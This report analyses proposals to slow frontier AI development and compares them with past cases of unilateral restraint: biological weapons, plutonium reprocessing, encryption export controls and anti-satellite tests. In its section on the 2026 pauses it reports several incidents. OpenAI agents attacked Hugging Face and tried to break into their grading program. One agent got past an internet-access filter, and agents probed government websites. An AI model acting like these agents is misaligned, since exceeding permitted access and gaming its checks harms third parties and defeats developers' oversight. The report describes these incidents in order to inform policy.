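The committees want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. This could even give hackers more to download. A bill in Congress would also promote American open-weight models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Uren thinks an American alternative is the best way to reduce reliance on China, and he finds the committees' account of the security risks in Chinese models vague.

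As long as American open-weight models are weaker than Chinese ones, publishing more of them gives attackers little new. If the programme succeeded and an American model took the lead, its release would give every state and criminal group a better model to download. Washington could hold back the most dangerous abilities, as Moonshot did, but the model would then be less useful to the defenders and companies Washington wanted to win over.

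## Slowing development at home: the pauses of 2026 and the argument about the lead

No government has stopped its developers from building frontier models, so nobody has seen how rivals would respond. The evidence comes from two American companies that paused their own training in 2026, and from estimates of how much Chinese progress depends on American progress.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

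OpenAI paused training after losing control of some of its AI agents. In July 2026 a swarm of them attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them, as Amodei recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

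In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In both months the company was repairing its own safety controls, and it did not ask rivals to stop.

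Anthropic, which had more time to plan its delay, postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

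*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. Ninety days would make a 360-day development cycle 25% longer and a 60-day cycle 150% longer.

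Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but it has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. In October, before its stock market listing, the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, but accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

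The delay may still have set Anthropic back very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, might be able to find out. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

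Anthropic's delay did not stop its rivals from releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Both companies must have started training these models before the delay, so the releases do not show that anyone took advantage of it, only how little one company can slow the field. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic stopped for good, Google or OpenAI would probably reach the same capability within months.

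### Amodei's argument about the lead

Amodei wants to slow AI development, but not halt it, so that companies have time to make their models safe and outsiders have time to confirm that they have. He calls this "pacing". He considers it urgent because AI has advanced much faster since the summer, as it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

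Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes "an extra year or two" of such work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

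His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which would require an exemption from competition law. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with China. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

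Amodei argues that if democracies slow AI development by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A country that develops AI at half its usual speed for a year loses six months of its lead.

This is why Amodei combines a slowdown with tighter export controls, which he hopes will lengthen the lead and leave more room to slow down. He also wants stronger measures against distillation and theft. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei backs three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

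A lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Democracies could gain that much time only if controls widened the lead, China slowed down too, or Chinese developers lost speed when American ones did. Amodei leaves out the last possibility when he sets his limit, because he assumes that Chinese projects would keep their pace.

### How large a lead is enough?

American officials have cited a lead of about the same size as a reason not to slow down. David Sacks, when he was Trump's adviser on AI, said the country was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China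 leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy people who want a bigger one before slowing down. Several people she met on a trip to Washington told her that tighter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough, and she concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

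Qian attributes this to anxiety. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point to another supposed Chinese advantage, such as talent, data or electricity. She argues that these advantages are often exaggerated or would make little difference during a slowdown. For example, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Chinese and American developers also pretrain their models on largely the same internet text.

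Amodei argues only that a slowdown must not exceed the lead, so his argument does not strictly require a lead of a particular size. Even a six-month lead would allow a three-month slowdown. But Qian has found a real weakness in how people use the argument. Unless someone commits in advance to slowing down once the lead reaches a certain size, every increase can become a reason to seek another.

### How much delay a halt would buy

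A simple calculation, which does not come from Amodei or Qian, shows how much depends on whether followers keep their pace. Suppose the leading country stops for good. The followers are L months behind, and they now advance at a fraction r of their former pace. A capability that is X months beyond today's frontier would have arrived in X months. The followers must instead make L + X months of progress at speed r, so it arrives after

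(L + X) ÷ r

months. The delay is that number minus X. The table uses a lag of 6 months (L = 6) and a capability 12 months beyond the frontier (X = 12).

| Followers' pace (r) | Months until they reach today's frontier | Months until the capability arrives | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 72 | 60 |

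If the followers keep their pace, the delay equals the lag, no matter how far away the capability is. If their pace halves, the delay is 24 months, and it would be longer for a more distant capability. If they speed up by half, perhaps because their government sees a chance to take the lead, the halt causes no delay.

By the same calculation, a country with a lead of L months can pause for at most L ÷ r months before others catch up. Amodei's limit is correct when r is 1. If r is 0.5, a country six months ahead could pause for a year.

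The followers' pace would probably slow once they caught up with the leader's existing models, because they could no longer learn from them and would have to make further advances on their own. If they kept their full pace for the first 6 months and then slowed to half, the capability would arrive after 30 months (6 + 12 ÷ 0.5), a delay of 18 months.

### How fast followers would go alone

The best available estimate, by the Institute for Progress, is based on computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports the institute's finding that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put them about 13 months ahead. Their measured lead is closer to seven months, and the institute attributes a Chinese gain of about six and a half months to distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology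 & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers gain even more from staying close behind American companies. Those companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which others can often buy for much less a few months later.

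These estimates give the size of a gap, whereas r is a speed. Suppose Chinese developers lost all this help but their own chips and methods kept improving as fast as before. They would fall to 13 months behind the old American schedule and then keep pace with it, so they would reach a capability 12 months beyond the frontier after 25 months. Because they start seven months behind, they would make 19 months of progress in that time, which is equivalent to an r of about 0.76 (19 ÷ 25).

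They might be slower than that. A 16-fold advantage in compute equals 13 months of progress only if effective computing power, which counts both chips and better methods, grows about 13-fold a year (16 to the power 12/13). If China's grew only fourfold a year after an American halt, r would be log 4 ÷ log 13, or about 0.54. Chip controls would lower r by slowing the growth of China's supply. ChinaTalk argues that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, so the loss of American research would also lower r.

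The conversion from compute to time is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years. At that rate, 16 times the compute would give a lead of 14 to 29 months, not 13.

Following the leader can also shape what a company tries to do. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who believes DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. It also reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap with American developers but would make it hard to surpass them. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

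If more Chinese companies follow ByteDance, they may fall further behind at first and then depend less on American progress. American safeguards against distillation could have the same effect. They would increase L but also raise r, because an American halt would no longer deprive Chinese developers of much help. A country that wanted a long pause would therefore have to consider how its controls affect both numbers.

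#### If the Chinese state stepped in

Beijing could respond to an American halt by spending more or by pooling several companies' chips. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so public money could make a large difference. But the money would help a company less if it could not buy enough chips.

Pooling compute could matter more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China puts 10% of the world's AI compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. The American company would then have one and a half to two times as much compute, which would amount to a lead of only two or three months at the growth rate calculated above. The scenario assumes this pooling and is not evidence that China is doing it. To pool the compute, engineers would have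 to make different kinds of chips in different data centres work together.

Chinese leaders might not respond in this way. Astral Codex Ten describes their strategy as following the leader quickly while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons, and argued in 2025 that they did not really believe in superintelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies what the two countries want. A government with those priorities would have less reason to rush for the frontier if the United States stopped. However, an American halt might persuade Beijing that frontier models matter more than it had thought.

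#### Slowing without stopping

ChinaTalk expects milder measures to reduce the United States' lead less than many people assume. If a government limited developers' compute, they would lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests, because each new level of capability requires several times more compute. At 13-fold growth a year, a developer that gave up half its compute would fall only about three months behind its earlier schedule.

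ChinaTalk also considers longer delays between training a model and releasing it. If American companies kept each model private for another six months, Chinese developers would wait six more months to learn from it, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. But such delays would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, which is what worries Amodei most.

### What race models predict

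In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study how rivalry affects safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

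The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile for the follower when

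s − Δ > s × (1 − e)

which means that s is greater than Δ ÷ e. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ ÷ e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Halving the enmity instead has exactly the same effect.

This model supports Amodei's view that a longer lead leaves more room for safety. It also suggests an answer to Qian's question in Washington. A lead is large enough for complete safety when Δ is at least as large as e, so the lead a country needs depends on how much its rival would hate to lose. Political rhetoric increases the lead needed by making defeat seem worse. The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took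 the lead.

The model leaves out two things that mattered in 2026. It treats the follower's capability as fixed, so in the model a leader that slows down cannot also slow its rival. It also assumes that carelessness always saves time, but OpenAI lost weeks of training because its agents had escaped its controls.

The New Indian Express summarises another model of a race between two countries, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the conditions, both countries pause, both race, or each would prefer to pause but fears that the other will cheat. In a fourth situation, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour with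 Beijing could do more to stop it from sprinting than another chip control would.

### Would China slow down too?

China's Commerce Ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down with restrictions on chips and models. His criticism is partly fair, because the controls that are supposed to give the United States room to slow down also make China less willing to slow down with it.

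The state newspaper China Daily still said the United States and China should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, and it welcomed the planned talks between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese standards officials also accept that AI may escape human control and say that developers must monitor it.

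Z.ai and Moonshot showed restraint over hacking but kept developing more capable models, so their behaviour is weak evidence that China would reciprocate a general slowdown.

Each country would also need a way to check that the other had slowed. A data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express puts it. Inspectors could limit compute or other inputs instead, but Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around such limits. Evaluators inside the companies could see more, but Beijing would have to let them into Chinese companies, and Washington would have to accept similar checks on American ones.

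The governments' talks have not reached that point. In September Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet.

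Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a limit on how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. According to the Straits Times, the two leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

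## Unilateral restraint and export controls in earlier technologies

Nobody knows whether China would follow an American slowdown in AI, but there is a record of what happened when the United States gave up or restricted other technologies on its own. It ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, in 1977 stopped plans to separate plutonium for civilian use, restricted exports of encryption software until 2000, and in 2022 renounced destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

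### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined American work to defensive research, such as immunisation, but still allowed research on offensive uses where defence required it. It also endorsed the aims of a ban that Britain had proposed that August.

Nixon gave up little of military value when he renounced biological weapons. The historian Jonathan Tucker explains in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) that American officials thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

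The example seemed to work, as the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. But American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet leadership had also already secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, at least seven of which could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to.

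The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for a long time because a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments got a detailed account of the programme only in October 1989, when the director of a major facility defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but in 2014 three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors.

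The Soviet programme began in 1928, so the American renunciation did not cause it, but American lies may have enlarged it. After 1969 a double agent told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. In their 2012 book, he and Raymond Zilinskas had written that the false stories may have led to a huge expansion of work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Both claims could be true if Soviet leaders would have broken the treaty anyway but made more anthrax because they believed the stories.

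Soviet scientists also kept the knowledge they had gained from the American programme. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had begun in the United States before 1969, and Soviet engineers apparently copied bomblets from published American reports. In 1990 the Soviet stockpile contained no genetically modified strains, despite nearly two decades of work on them. This may be because progress was slow without an American programme to follow, or because the army preferred agents it had already tested.

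### Plutonium

A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the used fuel, and the owner can then use it in a reactor or a bomb. India showed the danger in 1974 by exploding a device containing plutonium from a civilian reactor.

President Carter combined restraint at home with export controls, as Amodei proposes for AI. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), he deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, refused federal money for an unfinished plant in South Carolina, and kept an embargo on exports of reprocessing equipment. According to *The 1977 US policy to defer reprocessing*, a Stanford paper, he meant to set an example for other nations.

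America's allies Britain and France did the opposite. They "sensed an opportunity" (Forwood, MacKerron and Walker, *Endless Trouble*, 2019) and planned large plants to reprocess other countries' fuel. In May 1978 the House of Commons backed the British plant, THORP, by 224 votes to 80. Its operator soon had contracts to reprocess 2,673 tons of Japanese fuel and 969 tons of German fuel, and foreign customers paid most of the construction cost. The judge who led the public inquiry argued that THORP would help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, because other countries could put off building their own plants.

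The United States had more power over Japan, which needed American permission to reprocess US-supplied fuel. But Japan's prime minister called nuclear energy a matter of life and death, and in 1977 Carter let the country's first reprocessing plant open. An international study proposed by Carter did not endorse his opposition to reprocessing, and in 1988 the Reagan administration gave Japan advance permission to reprocess. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) puts Japan's plutonium stock in 2017 at 48 tons, most of it stored abroad, with no clear use. International inspectors assume that one bomb requires 8 kilograms, so the stock would be enough for 6,000 bombs.

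Low uranium prices later discouraged other countries from reprocessing, which the American example had failed to do. Reprocessing makes commercial sense only if fresh uranium is expensive. According to Keeny's *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, the price had risen to $40 a pound in the mid-1970s but was about $12 by 1997. Keeny chaired the study that had recommended the deferral, so he was defending his own advice, but he admits that the United States moved too quickly and found itself isolated.

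France's main plant for reprocessing foreign fuel opened in 1990 and Britain's THORP plant in 1994, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fuel reprocessing*. By then Britain had abandoned the type of reactor that was supposed to use the recovered plutonium. THORP averaged 400 tons a year, a third of its designed capacity, won no significant foreign business after its first contracts, and closed in 2018. Germany also gave up reprocessing, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New IPFM Report* (2015) still counted six countries with active civilian programmes, including China and Russia.

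### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1997 a Berkeley student used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At the same rate, a 56-bit key would have taken 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long, about 26 years.

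Before 1996, encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed exports of 56-bit software if the maker planned to add a way for an authorised party to recover the key. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists two main purposes for the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, which officials did not expect to prevent for ever, and the other was to give the government influence over commercial products.

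US export controls on encryption did not delay determined users for long. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators looked into the export for about three years and charged nobody. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so in 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of a new version in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a working program.

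Foreign companies sold strong encryption too. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than an earlier survey found 18 months before. At least 167 used strong methods, and their average quality was comparable to that of American products. A group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of the research, but the list of products is easy to check. The United States and its allies had agreed on common export rules in December 1998, so these products were on sale despite some coordination.

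The controls had more effect on people who used whatever came with their computers. Browsers that American companies exported had weak encryption, and a German firm, Brokat, won half of Europe's internet banking market by offering stronger encryption. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls the most powerful obstacle to encryption's spread. The campaign wanted the controls abolished, but its complaint implies that they were working to some extent. Many browsers and websites still supported the weak encryption after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick them into using it.

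The government relaxed the rules in January 2000 but kept a review of products before sale and the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* claims that the 1999 survey arguably contributed to the change. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that Congress was also considering bills to loosen the controls, so the survey was at most one cause.

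### Anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, air or sea, hoping to establish an international norm. Five months earlier, a Russian test had scattered debris across a busy part of low Earth orbit. China's 2007 test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, over 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

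It would be almost impossible for the United States to break its promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests in secret, because many countries track space debris. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022).

The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. It depends heavily on satellites, so it gains more than most countries from cleaner orbits. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), it had announced no plan since the Cold War to field a missile specifically for destroying satellites. The pledge still allows it to develop such a missile and test it without hitting anything.

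By early October 2022, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined the United States in promising not to destroy satellites in missile tests, The National (2022) reported. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all countries to make the same promise. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Besides the United States, only those three countries have destroyed a satellite in a missile test, so every country that copied the US promise gave up something it had never done.

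Support then almost stopped growing. The Secure World Foundation counted 37 countries with the commitment in November 2023 (*SWF Releases Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments*, 2023) and 38, including the United States, in about 2025.

No country is known to have carried out a destructive test between the pledge and the end of 2025, but this is weak evidence that the norm restrains anyone. The Arms Control Association counts 16 such tests since 1968, or about one every 3.4 years. If tests occurred at random at that rate, there would be a one-in-three chance of none in a period as long as the one since the pledge.

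### Why the results differed

| US decision | Who followed | Who carried on | Could outsiders see it? | What they hoped to gain | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End biological weapons, 1969 | most countries, by treaty | the Soviet Union | rarely | a weapon for a major war | 1972, without inspections |
| Defer reprocessing, 1977 | none of the main allies | Britain, France, Germany, Japan | yes | fuel and foreign contracts | none |
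| Control encryption exports, to 2000 | allies, in part | foreign companies and volunteers | products yes, copying no | sales and privacy | none, but common export rules |
| End destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | 37 countries | Russia, China and India made no pledge | yes | freedom to test | none, but a UN resolution |

Other countries' choices depended more on what they expected to gain than on how visible their actions were. Britain's THORP reprocessing plant was visible to everyone, but the country had made no promise to forgo reprocessing and expected to make money from it. Visibility matters once a country has made a promise, because it lets others catch a breach. The Soviet Union could sign the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and ignore it because it ran little risk of exposure.

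A promise to slow AI training would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the pledge against anti-satellite missile tests, because outsiders could not easily detect a violation.

### Are chips like fissile material?

Fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains a nuclear explosion, is hard to make, and inspectors can measure it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues give similar reasons for controlling AI chips. They argue that chips can be detected and counted, that their owners can deny them to others, and that very few companies can make the best ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, goes further and uses nuclear non-proliferation as a model for tracking AI chips and keeping them from hostile groups.

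The comparison is strongest on chip supply. China cannot buy the equivalent of ASML's best chipmaking machines from anyone else, whereas in 1978 Japan could turn to Britain and France for nuclear reprocessing. An American decision on chips therefore has more force than Carter's decision on reprocessing had, provided that the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea cooperate.

But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, while the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The earlier comparison of GPT-4 with DeepSeek's R1 implied that this computing requirement halves every eleven months or faster. At eleven months, it falls by a factor of about 44 over five years (2 to the power 60/11). If the plutonium requirement fell at the same rate, the 8 kilograms for a bomb would shrink to about 180 grams in that time, and inspectors would have to look for ever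 smaller amounts.

Another difference favours controls on chips, which need replacing far sooner than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a country that has enough for its bombs doesn't need to buy more. Chips fail, and within a few years newer ones are several times faster. A developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying, which gives a supplier repeated chances to refuse.

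Unlike plutonium, chips are also commercial products that companies ship by the million and customers can rent over the internet from another continent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Buyers of AI chips have no comparable bargain, so checks depend on American law and on the access other governments allow.

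### Are model weights like encryption software?

Published model weights spread as the encryption software PGP did, and a government that restricts its own companies cannot stop foreigners from publishing something similar. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND compared AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and stressed that governments can control physical assets much more easily than intangible ones.

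The comparison with encryption works less well for unpublished model weights. One programmer wrote the first version of PGP from methods that were already public, while only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies that made or sold encryption products, so an agreement among a few suppliers could not have worked, whereas an agreement between American and Chinese developers would cover nearly every frontier model.

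Good encryption also remains useful for decades, while a downloaded AI model soon becomes outdated. Someone who obtained PGP in 1991 had little need for American encryption software afterwards.

Encryption and AI models also carry different risks. Encryption mainly protects its users, so its spread made online banking and shopping safer even as it made spying harder. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so delaying its spread is more valuable if defenders use the extra time.

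### Commercial value and speed

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies often hold back technologies that look valuable, such as nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. She concedes that the weapons on her list may not be very useful. That was largely true of the weapons covered by the American decisions of 1969 and 2022, and reprocessing nuclear fuel turned out to lose money. But AI already earns companies such as Nvidia enormous sums, so a country that stopped developing it would give up far more than the United States did under Nixon or Carter, and its rivals would have more to gain by continuing.

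The encryption controls also ended partly because American software companies were losing customers to foreign competitors around the world. Chip controls have cost Nvidia much of the Chinese market, but no foreign company yet sells an equally good chip elsewhere. If Huawei begins to win customers outside China, the chip industry will probably press Washington harder to relax the controls.

AI also leaves much less time for one country's restraint to influence others. The biological weapons treaty was signed 28 months after Nixon's announcement and took nearly three more years to enter into force. Britain's THORP reprocessing plant opened 16 years after Parliament approved it, and by then cheap uranium had removed much of the reason for building it. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by only a few months, so a rival could match a paused developer long before diplomats finished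 a treaty or market conditions showed that competing was not worthwhile.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a model for AI and would rather strengthen defences. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that falling costs would make the controls ever harder to enforce. They also fear that concentrating AI in a few companies would leave society more fragile, because one failure or theft could do great damage. Their argument is strongest for capabilities that many developers can already afford. At the frontier, a few companies still depend on one Dutch manufacturer's machines, which gives governments a control point they never had with encryption.
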